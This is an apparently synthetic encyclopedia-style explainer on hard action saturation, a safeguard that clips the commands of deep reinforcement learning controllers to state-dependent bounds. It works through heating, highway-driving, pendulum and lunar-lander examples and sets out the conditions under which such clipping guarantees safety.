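# Hard action saturation as a safety override for deep reinforcement learning controllers

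## What is hard action saturation, and what does it override?

Hard action saturation is a safeguard for equipment controlled by a neural network. A fixed rule sets the lowest and highest acceptable commands for the equipment's current condition and replaces any command outside this range with the nearer limit, regardless of how the network arrived at it. It is mainly used with networks that learn by trial and error, since these issue many bad commands before they issue good ones.

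An ordinary thermostat switches the heater on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. A learning controller can do better by warming the room ahead of a cold evening, or by holding back when the afternoon sun will warm it anyway. But early in its training, it can also heat an already hot room for hours. Hard action saturation overrides the network with a thermostat-like rule when the room is too cold or too hot, and lets the network control the heater the rest of the time.

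### The control loop and the learner

At each step, the controller receives a measurement, called the state, and sends a command, called the action. *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022) presents one of the two main versions of the method, built around a simulated bedroom in NEST, a research building in Switzerland. The state held the time, the weather, the room temperature and the comfort limits. The action was a single number between −1 and 1, which the controller chose every 15 minutes. In the heating season, −1 turns the heating off, 0 sets it to half power and 1 sets it to full power.

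The room's next temperature depends on more than the heater. Sunlight through the window and cold air outside also move it, and the controller sets neither. Control engineers call such an influence a disturbance. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $w_t$ the disturbance, the loop is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t),$$

where $f$ stands for the physics of the room.

The rule that turns a state into an action is the policy, written $\pi(s)$. A thermostat's policy is a pair of thresholds. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and a training program (researchers usually call program and policy together the agent) adjusts the network from experience. The experience comes with a score after every step, the reward. For the bedroom, Di Natale and colleagues used

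$$r = -\max\{L - T,\; T - U,\; 0\} - \alpha E,$$

where $T$ is the room temperature, $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper comfort limits, $E$ is the energy used in the step, and $\alpha$ sets how much energy matters against comfort. With limits of 21 and 24 °C, a room at 26 °C loses two points for discomfort and a room at 22 °C loses none. Both lose something for whatever heat they draw.

Training aims to maximize the return, which is the total reward over an episode, rather than the reward of a single step. In the bedroom, an episode lasted up to three days. Most algorithms multiply later rewards by a factor slightly below one for each step of delay. The return matters because rooms respond slowly to heating, so heating at five in the morning uses energy immediately but improves comfort hours later.

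Most work on action saturation uses two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return if the controller takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. Training moves the actor toward actions with higher estimated returns and corrects the critic's estimates against what actually happened. To make those corrections, the program stores each step's state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer. Both networks learn from batches of steps drawn from this buffer.

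A critic has no data on untried actions, so the program has to explore by trying some that the policy does not yet prefer. With a continuous heater, it usually adds random noise to the actor's output. With an on-off device, it occasionally chooses on or off at random. Costanzo, Iacovella and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental analysis of data-driven control for a building heating system*, replaced the learned choice with a coin toss 40% of the time on the first day and 20% of the time by the fifth.

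### Why an untrained policy is dangerous

The weights of a new network are random, so at first the policy is an arbitrary function of the state. Di Natale and colleagues plotted the temperature in the bedroom before any training. The ordinary agent held the heating roughly constant, and the temperature rose off the top of the chart. This does no harm in a simulation, and even in a real bedroom overheating is a minor problem. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) discusses systems where mistakes are more serious, such as a data centre whose temperatures and pressures must stay under their thresholds, a robot arm with limits on angle and torque, and a car that has to keep its distance.

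An untrained policy can also behave badly for a long time. According to Di Natale and colleagues, learning a room-temperature policy from scratch can take years of data, which is why most people train in simulation first. Some bad behavior may remain even after long training. *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, 2022) presents the other main version of the method and tests it mainly on a simulated three-lane highway. Drivers without any safeguard crashed often early in training and still crashed occasionally after a great deal of it.

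### The clipping rule

Call the actor's output plus any exploration noise the proposed action, and the command that reaches the heater the applied action. Hard action saturation connects them by

$$a_{\text{applied}} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\pi(s) + \varepsilon,\; a_{\min}(s),\; a_{\max}(s)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $a_{\min}(s)$ and $a_{\max}(s)$ are the action bounds for the present state, and $\mathrm{clip}(x, l, u) = \max(l, \min(u, x))$. If the action has several components, such as speed and steering, the same operation runs on each of them separately.

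If the room is somewhat too warm, the designer's rule for that temperature might allow at most a quarter of full power, which sets the bounds at −1 and −0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. If the actor's output is 0.3 and the noise adds 0.1, the proposed action is 0.4, or 70% power. The applied action is the upper bound of −0.5, or 25% power. A proposed action of −0.8, or 10% power, would pass through unchanged. In a room that is too cold, the lower bound rises, so the heater comes on even if the proposed action is zero power.

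The rule adds noise inside the brackets, before clipping, because noise may push even a well-trained actor's sensible action out of bounds. If the rule clipped first, that out-of-bounds action could reach the heater. The rule cannot override disturbances such as sunlight, which warms the room regardless of the heater command. It also depends on accurate measurement. If the thermometer reads five degrees low, the bounds will suit a room five degrees colder than the real one.

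Both 2022 papers keep the rule on after training. In Di Natale and colleagues' version, the noise then drops to zero but the bounds stay, so no command outside the bounds reaches the equipment during or after training.

The word "hard" distinguishes saturation from a penalty, which subtracts something from the reward whenever a bad action occurs. The bedroom's reward already penalises discomfort, but the untrained agent still overheated the room because a penalty acts only through learning. The controller has to do the harmful thing and receive the low score often enough for the critic's estimates to change. Dalal and colleagues make the same general point and tested it in four simulated tasks where an object had to stay clear of walls. They tried six widths for the penalised zone near the walls. At every width a significant share of the episodes ended in a violation, and the best width differed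 from task to task with no visible pattern. They used only one size of penalty for each kind of task, so better tuning might have reduced the number of violations. It could not have prevented them all from the first episode, because the network would not yet have learned anything from the penalty.

The clipping rule is also hard in a second, more technical sense. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on this family of safeguards, distinguishes hard clamping from smooth clamping. Hard clamping leaves commands inside the range unchanged and moves those outside it to the nearest limit. Smooth clamping passes all commands through a curve such as the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens toward the limits and so slightly changes acceptable commands too.

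### Three limits that are easy to confuse

The heater has a maximum output, reached when its valve is fully open. This actuator limit is set by the hardware and is the same in every state. Standard learning algorithms handle it easily, for instance by ending the actor with a function whose output stays between −1 and 1. The limit gives no protection, because it allows full power at 30 °C as well as at 18 °C.

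The action bounds $a_{\min}(s)$ and $a_{\max}(s)$ move with the state and lie inside the actuator limits. If $a_{\text{low}}$ and $a_{\text{up}}$ are the fixed limits of the hardware, then

$$a_{\text{low}} \le a_{\min}(s) \le a_{\max}(s) \le a_{\text{up}}.$$

When the room is comfortable, the inner bounds can equal the outer ones, leaving the network the full range of actions. Both inner bounds can be −1 when the room is far too hot, which forces the action to −1 whatever the network outputs.

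The requirement that the room stay between 21 and 24 °C, by contrast, is a state constraint. It limits the temperature, which the controller influences but does not set. A controller can respect its action bounds at every step and still break a state constraint. On a bright day, the heating can be off, as the bounds require, and the room can still pass 24 °C. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the state constraint at that moment because it has not hit the wall, but no braking command it can carry out will prevent the collision.

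Di Natale and colleagues deliberately chose to limit the action. They argue that state constraints are harder to handle because they turn into complicated action bounds that the controller must recompute at each step, whereas anyone can write down a rule such as "do not heat a room that is already at 26 °C". However, limiting the action gives a narrower guarantee, because clipping ensures only that the command lies within the bounds. Any guarantee about the temperature, or about the distance to the next car, depends on the designer choosing bounds that have that effect.

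### Where the idea comes from

Engineers were overriding controllers they didn't fully trust long before deep learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) addressed factories that would not install better control software because the last code change had stopped production. Their Simplex architecture lets new software run on a working plant even though it may contain errors. They divided the plant's states into operational states, mishaps, and hazardous states in between, and compared the edge of the operational region to the current at which a circuit breaker trips. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) addressed the control side of the architecture and demonstrated it on a semiconductor deposition process.

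Hobbs and colleagues describe a version in which a monitor tracks the plant, and a switch transfers control from an untrusted controller to a simple, verified backup when the plant is close to an unsafe state. The untrusted controller can be of any kind, including a person. For example, in May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up.

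A switch of this kind replaces the whole command, while clipping removes only the excess. In the bedroom example, a Simplex design would switch control of the heater to the old thermostat at some temperature. Saturation would first reduce the power the network requests, and would take over completely only where the two bounds meet.

Heating researchers had combined learning controllers with overrides well before 2022. Costanzo and colleagues tested this combination in a real room with two air conditioners. A backup controller forced the heating on at the lower temperature limit and off above the upper one. Once the heating started, the backup controller also kept it on until the room reached the upper limit, to avoid switching too often. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater* (2015) describes a similar arrangement for hot water, in which the learner is not given the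 override's logic but can measure what the override did. By 2017, *Direct Load Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads Based on Sparse Observations* had used the same scheme with deep networks. In all three, the action was either on or off, so there was no range of power to trim.

In 2018, Dalal and colleagues introduced a safety layer for continuous actions. It uses a model learned from past data to find the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps a measured quantity within its limit. The 2022 papers dropped the learned model and let the designer state the bounds directly. De Cooman and colleagues believed they were the first to apply state-dependent action bounds. Given the heating papers, that claim is too broad, but it is fair if limited to a moving interval of continuous actions inside a deep reinforcement learning method. Di Natale and colleagues arrived at such bounds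 at about the same time, but they wanted faster learning at least as much as safety.

De Cooman and colleagues also use a different mechanism, rescaling actions instead of clipping them. Their network always produces a number between −1 and 1, and a formula maps that whole range onto the current bounds. In the warm room above, with bounds of −1 and −0.5, the simplest such formula, a linear one, turns an output of 0.4 into −0.65, where clipping gives −0.5. It turns an output of −0.8, which clipping would leave unchanged, into −0.95. Rescaling is therefore closely related to hard action saturation, but not strictly the same. It guarantees that the applied action lies within the bounds, but when the bounds are tight it changes almost every action, including acceptable ones. *Comfort by Construction* (2026), which compares the two approaches for driving, points out that clipping has the opposite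 drawback, turning many different requests into the same command at the edge of the range.

The wider field is now called action-constrained reinforcement learning. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) defines it by a set of feasible actions that depends on the state. The simplest such set is an interval. Older approaches remain in use, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) summarises their weaknesses. Safety filters, which check where an action leads before allowing it, must solve an optimisation problem at runtime and can make the command switch rapidly back and forth. With a Simplex switch, the backup controller's certified region of recovery limits what the untrusted controller can do. Hard action saturation requires neither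 the optimisation nor the certified region. It needs only a lower and an upper action limit for every state, which the designer must find a rule to set.

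## How is the limit on an action calculated from the state?

A designer can base the limits on common sense about how a good controller behaves, as Di Natale and colleagues did for a heated bedroom. A designer can also calculate them from the worst thing that could happen next, as De Cooman and colleagues did for cars on a highway. Both rules take only a few lines of algebra.

### The simulated bedroom

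The NEST bedroom is one of two in an apartment, with a living room between them. Ceiling panels heat the bedroom with hot water in winter and cool it with cold water in summer. In *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) had trained controllers for this room without saturation, and the saturation study builds on their set-up.

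All the training took place in a simulator fitted to more than three years of measurements from the apartment. A plain neural network fitted to such data may fail to learn even that heating warms a room, and a controller trained on it could learn nonsensical behaviour. The simulator therefore splits the predicted temperature into two parts. A neural network predicts how the room would drift with the sunshine and the time of day. A linear formula then adds warmth in proportion to the heating power and accounts for heat exchanged with the outdoors and the neighbouring room. In this simulator, more heating always makes the room warmer, which is the only physical fact the saturation rule depends on.

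From 20:00 to 08:00, the lower comfort limit $L$ is 23 °C and the upper comfort limit $U$ is 24 °C. During the day, when the bedroom is usually empty, $L$ drops to 21 °C in the heating season and $U$ rises to 26 °C in the cooling season. The controller's state also includes the neighbouring room's temperature and the temperature and weather readings from the previous three hours. In the earlier study, Di Natale and colleagues weighted energy in the reward so that drawing one kilowatt carried the same penalty as being half a degree outside the limits.

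They trained with TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overrate actions. Each episode replayed conditions from a random stretch of the measurements. After every simulated day of training, they tested the controller on 50 three-day stretches it had not seen. In the saturation study, they ran eight settings of the rule this way, alongside two ordinary controllers.

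### The heating rule

Di Natale and colleagues reasoned that a good controller gradually stops heating once the room reaches the upper comfort limit, and gradually starts once it falls below the lower one. Their rule puts numbers on this with two margins, $m$ and $n$, both in degrees. The network keeps its full range of actions until the temperature is $m$ degrees outside the comfort limits. The bounds then tighten, and at $n$ degrees outside they leave it no choice. The formulas are

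$$a_{\min}(s) = 2\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{(L-m)-T}{n-m},\,0,\,1\right)^2 - 1,$$

$$a_{\max}(s) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{T-(U+m)}{n-m},\,0,\,1\right)^2.$$

The fraction measures how far the temperature has moved from the inner margin to the outer one, and the clip keeps it between 0 and 1. The twos and ones only convert the result to the action scale, which runs from −1 to 1. As a share of full power, the cap is one minus the squared fraction, and the floor on the cold side is the squared fraction.

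For example, if $U$ = 24 °C, $m$ = 0 and $n$ = 0.5, a temperature of 24.25 °C is halfway between the margins, so the fraction is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. The upper bound is then $1 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, or 75% power. At 24.5 °C the fraction reaches 1, the bound reaches −1, and the heating is off.

| Room temperature | Upper bound $a_{\max}$ | Most heating allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 24.0 °C | 1 | 100% |
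| 24.1 °C | 0.92 | 96% |
| 24.25 °C | 0.5 | 75% |
| 24.4 °C | −0.28 | 36% |
| 24.5 °C | −1 | off |

Because of the square, the cap falls slowly at first. It drops by 4 percentage points of power over the first tenth of a degree and by 36 over the last, whereas a linear ramp would drop by 20 over every tenth.

The cold side works the same way, with a floor on power instead of a cap. With the daytime limit of $L$ = 21 °C, a room at 20.75 °C gets at least 25% power, even if the network outputs less. At 20.5 °C it gets full power regardless of the network's output. The floor and the cap cannot conflict, since the floor rises only when the room is below $L$ and the cap falls only when the room is above $U$.

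The same formulas work for cooling, because the action scale always runs from colder to warmer. In summer, −1 means full cooling and 1 means no cooling. If the upper limit is 26 °C and the room is at 26.25 °C, the upper bound is again 0.5, but here it forces the cooling to run at 25% or more.

Since $L$ and $U$ depend on the time of day, the bounds on the action can jump even when the temperature is constant. Suppose the room is at 22 °C at 19:45 on a winter evening. The lower limit is 21 °C, so the network may leave the heating off. At 20:00 the limit rises to 23 °C, which makes the room 1 °C too cold, and with $n$ = 0.5 the rule immediately sets the heating to full power. The formulas don't use any information about the next hour, so the network has to warm the room in advance. It can learn to do this, as the controllers without saturation did in the earlier study when they started heating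 before the limits tightened.

The difference $n - m$ is the width of the ramp. Across the eight settings, the width ranged from 1 degree ($m$ = 0, $n$ = 1) to 0.025 degrees ($m$ = 0.075, $n$ = 0.1). With $m$ = 0.2 and $n$ = 0.25, the heater may run at full power at 24.2 °C and has to be off at 24.25 °C. As $m$ approaches $n$, the ramp steepens into a vertical step, and the rule becomes an on/off switch $n$ degrees beyond the comfort limit. The paper allows $m$ and $n$ to be equal, but the formulas then divide by zero, so a programmer who wants an on/off switch has to code it separately.

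Even in that form, the rule differs from many thermostats because it has no memory. It removes the floor on the action as soon as the temperature is back inside the margin, whereas one of the conventional controllers in the earlier study starts heating at the lower temperature limit and continues until the room has warmed by one degree.

### The braking rule

De Cooman and colleagues' virtual driver travels around a closed loop of highway with a speed limit of 30 m/s (108 km/h). Its policy chooses a desired speed and a desired position across the road, and conventional motion controllers carry out both.

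The bound on speed comes from asking whether the driver could still avoid a crash if the car ahead braked as hard as it can. A car that brakes from speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $b$ travels $v^2/2b$ before it stops. Let the leading car drive at $v_L$, the following car at $v_F$, and let the gap between them be $\Delta x$. If both brake fully at the same moment, the gap left when they have stopped is

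$$\Delta x + \frac{v_L^2}{2b} - \frac{v_F^2}{2b}.$$

De Cooman and colleagues require this to exceed a minimum safe gap, $\Delta x_{\text{safe}}$. Solving for the follower's speed gives the upper bound

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_L^2 + 2b\,(\Delta x - \Delta x_{\text{safe}})}.$$

With a leader at 20 m/s, a deceleration of 5 m/s², a gap of 30 m and a safe gap of 10 m, the bound is $\sqrt{400 + 200}$, or about 24.5 m/s. The follower needs 60 m to stop from that speed and the leader needs 40 m, so the gap shrinks from 30 m to the safe gap of 10 m.

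The full criterion also requires the current gap to exceed the safe gap. A follower that is slower than its leader falls further behind as both brake, so the gap is smallest at the start.

The formula gives sensible bounds over most of its range. When the gap equals the safe gap, the bound equals the leader's speed. If another car cuts in at 20 m/s and leaves a gap of only 5 m, the bound falls to 18.7 m/s and the driver has to drop back. At a gap of 60 m the bound reaches the speed limit, so it no longer restricts a driver who obeys the limit. The formula fails when a stationary car is closer than the safe gap, because the number under the square root is negative, and the program has to substitute a speed of zero.

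The rule computes a speed bound for each visible car ahead that overlaps the driver's path, and applies the lowest. This bound limits the desired speed, not the actual speed. A car travelling at 28 m/s when the bound drops to 24.5 m/s still has to slow down, so any protection also depends on how quickly the motion controller brakes.

The rule also uses the braking criterion to set the bounds on lateral position. For each position across the road, it checks every visible car that the driver would overlap there. If the other car is ahead, the driver must be able to stop behind it. If the other car is behind, it must be able to stop behind the driver. A position is safe when the criterion holds for all of these cars. The two bounds are the ends of the nearest and largest unbroken stretch of safe positions.

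Suppose the driver is travelling at 24 m/s and a car in the left lane is 25 m behind at 28 m/s. With the same deceleration as before, an emergency stop would leave a gap of $25 + 57.6 - 78.4 = 4.2$ m. This is less than 10 m, so the left lane is closed. If the driver were travelling at 26 m/s, the gap would be 14.2 m and the lane would be open. A driver with a clear road ahead can therefore open the lane by speeding up first, and the network can learn to do this.

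### When the safe actions lie in two places

De Cooman and colleagues acknowledge that one interval per state is sometimes too few. A driver can avoid an obstacle straight ahead by going left or right, but any single interval that contains both options also contains the obstacle. The rule therefore has to allow only one side, so the formula determines a tactical choice that the network was supposed to learn. For lateral position the loss is probably modest, because a car cannot reach a lane without crossing the positions in between. The loss is more serious when the action is a direction of travel.

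Grams (2023), in *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, studied that case with a simulated drone that moves forward a fixed distance at each step and chooses only its heading. An obstacle in front splits the allowed headings into two separate intervals, and more obstacles can split them further. Clipping to the nearest allowed heading is still possible, but the result jumps from one interval to the other at the middle of the gap. If the drone may turn at least 20 degrees left or at least 35 degrees right, a request for 7 degrees right becomes 20 degrees left, while a request for 8 degrees right becomes 35 degrees right. A little noise can therefore send the drone around the other side of the obstacle.

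Grams compared this nearest-action method with penalties, random replacement, several ways of mapping the network's output onto the allowed set, and two new methods that handle any number of intervals. When the obstacles first appeared after training, the only effective method was to divide the headings into a fixed list and remove the forbidden ones. When the obstacles were present during training, no method was consistently best, and the choice seemed to depend on the task. There is therefore no standard way to handle more than one interval.

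*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends action limits from intervals to convex sets, which can express limits that link several components of an action, such as speed and steering. This does not necessarily solve the problem that intervals have with an obstacle. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a set that allows both "left" and "right" also allows the actions between them, including those that steer into the obstacle.

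### What the designer has to know

The heating rule uses only a thermometer reading, the comfort limits, and two margins in degrees that the designer chooses. It doesn't require knowing how powerful the heater is, how well the walls hold heat, or how much the sun can warm the room in 15 minutes. But the rule doesn't predict where the temperature will end up, so $n$ = 0.5 is a judgment about when heating seems unreasonable.

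The braking rule makes a prediction, so it needs the distance and speed of every relevant car and the deceleration that both cars can achieve. De Cooman and colleagues acknowledge that it also relies on two simplifications: the follower reacts instantly, and both cars brake equally hard. In the example above, if the leader could brake at 6 m/s² instead of 5, it would stop in 33 m and the final gap would shrink from 10 m to about 3 m. A reaction time of half a second would add 12 m to the follower's stopping distance, which is more than the whole safe gap.

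A more detailed rule removes both simplifications. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which turns the legal duty of care into formulas for driving. Brosowsky, in *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, applied it to a learned controller that follows the car ahead. In the worst case considered there, the follower goes on accelerating at $a_+$ during a reaction time $\rho$ and only then brakes at $b_F$, while the leader brakes at $b_L$ from the start. The distance needed is

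$$d = v_F\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_+\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + a_+\rho)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L},$$

or zero if this comes out negative. Brosowsky set the reaction time to 0.5 s, the acceleration to 3 m/s², and the decelerations to 7 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. For a follower at 24.5 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s, the formula gives about 36 m. The simpler rule accepted 30 m, even though the example assumed weaker brakes.

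The controller here chooses an acceleration, so the bounds apply to acceleration. Below the distance $d$, the upper bound is full braking. If this were the only rule, the car would brake violently the moment it came too close. Brosowsky therefore lets the upper bound fall gradually as the gap shrinks toward $d$. At each gap, the bound is the acceleration from which the car could still just avoid a collision by increasing its braking at a limited rate. Like the ramp between $m$ and $n$, this avoids a sudden change, but physics determines its shape, and the program has to solve an equation numerically at every step, usually one of the fourth degree.

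The lower bound comes from an industry standard for cruise control, which limits ordinary braking to 3.5 m/s² at speeds above 20 m/s. Unlike the heating bounds, these bounds can cross, because avoiding a crash sometimes takes harder braking than the standard allows. When they do, Brosowsky replaces the lower bound with the upper one, which leaves a single permitted action.

Even with the extra detail, the rule depends on judgement, because someone has to decide how hard the car ahead might brake and how slowly one's own car might react. Using the worst case for every value would produce enormous gaps between cars. Brosowsky describes the chosen values as a trade-off between safety and practical distances, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to settle such values in discussion with regulators. Errors in these values are also more dangerous than a badly chosen comfort margin, because if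 the rule assumes stronger braking than the car can achieve, it will permit speeds from which the car cannot stop in time.

### The pendulum and the lunar lander

De Cooman and colleagues also wrote bounds for two standard test problems, and these bounds are more like the heating rule. In one problem, the controller applies a torque between −2 and 2 to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The bounds allow the full range of torques when the pendulum is far from the top. Near the top, they require a torque of at least 1.9 against the motion if the pendulum is moving fast, or a torque back toward upright that increases with the lean if it is moving slowly.

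Another set of bounds discourages the pendulum from moving through the right-hand side. The designers had to keep these bounds loose because the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the controller has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. Stricter bounds made the task impossible. A rule can therefore be reasonable in each individual state and still make the goal unreachable.

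The lunar lander has a main engine underneath and an engine on each side. When it descends too fast, the bounds switch the main engine on at just over half power. When it tilts too far and is not already rotating back, they fire the side engine that rights it. For every other state, the paper gives the upper bound on the side engines as −1. This must be a misprint for 1, since a bound of −1 would keep the right engine at full power nearly all the time.

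Calculating these bounds is separate from enforcing them. The developer dcbr's code for both problems, *State-dependent action bounds*, can enforce the same bounds by clipping or by any of three rescaling formulas. De Cooman and colleagues note that the lander's bounds do not rule out crashes and that a designer could tighten them further.

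## When does limiting the action keep the system safe?

Clipping guarantees that the command stays within its bounds, but whether this keeps the system safe depends on the system's physics. A car at 10 m/s whose brakes can slow it by 5 m/s² needs $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ m to stop. If a rule lets the network control this car until it reaches a line it must not cross, and only then forces full braking, the car will stop 10 m past the line even though every command was within its bounds.

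Moving the trigger back by 10 m solves the problem only if the brakes deliver their full force at once and the sensors are exact. Each imperfection adds distance:

| What the rule allows for | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Full braking at 5 m/s², nothing else | 10.0 m |
| A downhill slope that cancels 1 m/s² of the braking | 12.5 m |
| A speedometer that reads up to 0.5 m/s too low | 13.8 m |
| Half a second at constant speed before the brakes act | 19.0 m |
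| A distance sensor that reads up to 1 m too long | 20.0 m |

With all of these included, the rule must trigger at twice the original distance. If the slope is so steep and icy that the car speeds up even with its brakes fully on, no distance is long enough.

### Control-invariant sets

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller et al., 2026) points out that some states satisfy every constraint now but lead to a violation that no later action can prevent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl et al., 2026) describes a system in such a state as past a "point of no return". The car passes that point when its distance to the line becomes shorter than its stopping distance. To keep it from crossing the line, the designer has to keep it inside a smaller set of states from which it can still stop.

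Control theory calls this a control-invariant set. Let $C$ be the states that satisfy the constraints, $A$ the actions the hardware can carry out, and $W$ the disturbances the designer is prepared for. A set $S$ inside $C$ is control-invariant if, for every state $s$ in $S$, some action $a$ in $A$ gives

$$f(s, a, w) \in S \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

For the car, with ideal brakes and sensors, $S$ contains every state in which the distance to the line is at least $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the braking deceleration. Full braking keeps the car in this set.

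Hard saturation needs more than the existence of one safe action, because the network may choose anything between the bounds. Let $A_S(s)$ be the set of all actions that keep the system in $S$ whatever the disturbance. The system stays safe if it starts in $S$ and if

$$[a_{\min}(s),\, a_{\max}(s)] \subseteq A_S(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in S.$$

The proof is by induction. If the current state is in $S$, every action within the bounds leads to another state in $S$, where the same argument applies. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it covers a randomly initialized network as well as a trained one. By contrast, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses a set that depends on the policy. A state is feasible if the current policy would continue to satisfy the constraints from there, so the set can change as the policy learns.

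The practical conditions for a guarantee follow from the formula:

- The bounds must tighten at the edge of $S$, while there is still room to act, and not at the edge of $C$.
- The saturated action must be strong enough against the worst disturbance in $W$. Otherwise $A_S(s)$ is empty at the edge and no choice of bounds helps.
- If the sensors can be wrong, the permitted actions must be safe for every state that could have produced the reading.
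- If commands take time to act, the state must include those already on their way, since the controller can no longer change them.

The length of a control step matters for the same reason that delay does. If the controller acts every half second, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 5 m between decisions.

### Testing the published rules

The highway rule comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its braking criterion uses the gap between two cars plus the leader's stopping distance minus the follower's. When both cars brake at the same rate $b$, the gap changes at the rate $v_L - v_F$, while the leader's stopping distance shrinks at $v_L$ and the follower's at $v_F$. These changes cancel, so the quantity stays constant. If the leader brakes more gently, the quantity grows. The states that satisfy the criterion therefore form a control-invariant set, provided that the leader never brakes harder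 than $b$ and the follower can brake at $b$ immediately.

The second assumption is demanding because a separate motion controller does the braking. When the leader brakes fully and the follower is driving at its speed bound, the bound falls at exactly $b$. The motion controller must immediately brake at full strength to keep up, and any lag uses up part of the minimum safe gap. Robot arms raise a similar problem, since a limit on contact force depends on both the command and what the low-level controller is doing. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates its action limits from that controller's live state.

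De Cooman and colleagues trained each version of the driver ten times, and the drivers with bounds never crashed. The other cars in the simulator followed fixed, deterministic rules, and some used a lane-change model designed to limit how hard other drivers have to brake. A real driver who cuts in closely can put the follower outside the invariant set even if the follower does nothing wrong. The lack of crashes therefore supports the rule in fairly considerate traffic, but provides little evidence that it would work with a leader that has better brakes or after a reckless cut-in.

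The lunar-lander rule is not based on such a set. It uses the same descent-speed threshold at every height, but a speed that is harmless high above the ground may be too fast to correct near it, so the rule can trigger too late. With the bounds, far fewer test landings ended in a crash or far from the landing zone, but some still did.

Room heating fails a different condition. When sunlight warms a room that is already at its upper temperature limit, the room exceeds the limit even with the heating off, so $A_S(s)$ is empty and no bounds on the heater can guarantee that limit. In summer, the guarantee is possible if the cooling can remove heat faster than the sun supplies it. Even then, it holds only for a range somewhat wider than the comfort limits, because Di Natale and colleagues' rule acts only after the temperature has crossed a limit. The evening jump in the lower limit also causes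 a violation, which the rule could prevent only by raising the minimum heating earlier in the evening.

The designer also has to decide what belongs in $W$. Li, Chu and Kalabić (2019), in *Dynamics-Enabled Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculated a safe set for a car's active suspension, with limits on suspension and tyre movement, body acceleration and actuator force. They assumed bumps up to a chosen size and duration, followed by smooth road. They acknowledge that this assumption makes no sense in theory, because the calculation starts afresh at every step and a new bump could always follow. In practice it works if bumps are rare enough that the effect of each dies away before the next. Their controller violated no constraint in training or testing, but the guarantee doesn't cover a long enough stretch of potholes.

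### Looking one step ahead

A designer who can't write down $S$ can try to predict the effect of each action instead. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues predicts a single step. For each measured quantity $c$ that must stay below a limit $c_{\max}$, they fit the model

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a,$$

where $s'$ is the next state and a small neural network supplies $g(s)$, the sensitivity of the quantity to each component of the action. The layer then finds the action closest to the proposed one whose predicted result respects the limit. If only one limit is active at a time, the answer is a formula:

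$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top a - c_{\max}}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right\}.$$

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball 0.1 in a step. A proposed velocity of 1 would take it to 0.95. The formula gives $\lambda = 5$ and a corrected velocity of 0.5, which takes the ball to 0.9. When the action is a single number, the safety layer is hard action saturation with bounds from a learned model. In this example, it clips the velocity at an upper bound of $(0.9 - 0.85)/0.1 = 0.5$.

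Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on the four tasks where penalties had failed, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. They first collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and fitted the model to them. A network with ten hidden neurons was enough. In the training that followed, the layer prevented every violation in all ten runs of each task. This result excludes the random episodes, some of which could end at a wall. On real equipment, the designer would need existing records or a backup controller to get this data safely.

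The two kinds of task differ in how quickly an action affects the position. The ball's controller sets its velocity, so the position responds at once, while the spaceship's controller sets the thrust, which changes the velocity first and then the position. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) explains the difference using a constraint's relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the constraint with respect to time before the action appears. A limit on position has relative degree 1 if the controller sets velocity and 2 if it sets acceleration, and the controller has to act further ahead when the degree is higher.

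Predicting one step ahead is not enough for the spaceship, so Dalal and colleagues added a margin that made the layer start correcting 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide. The margin is not calculated from the ship's speed, although a ship moving twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop. The correction formula also has no limit on thrust, so the corrected action may require more thrust than the engines can deliver. Zero violations is therefore an experimental result for the ships and speeds tested.

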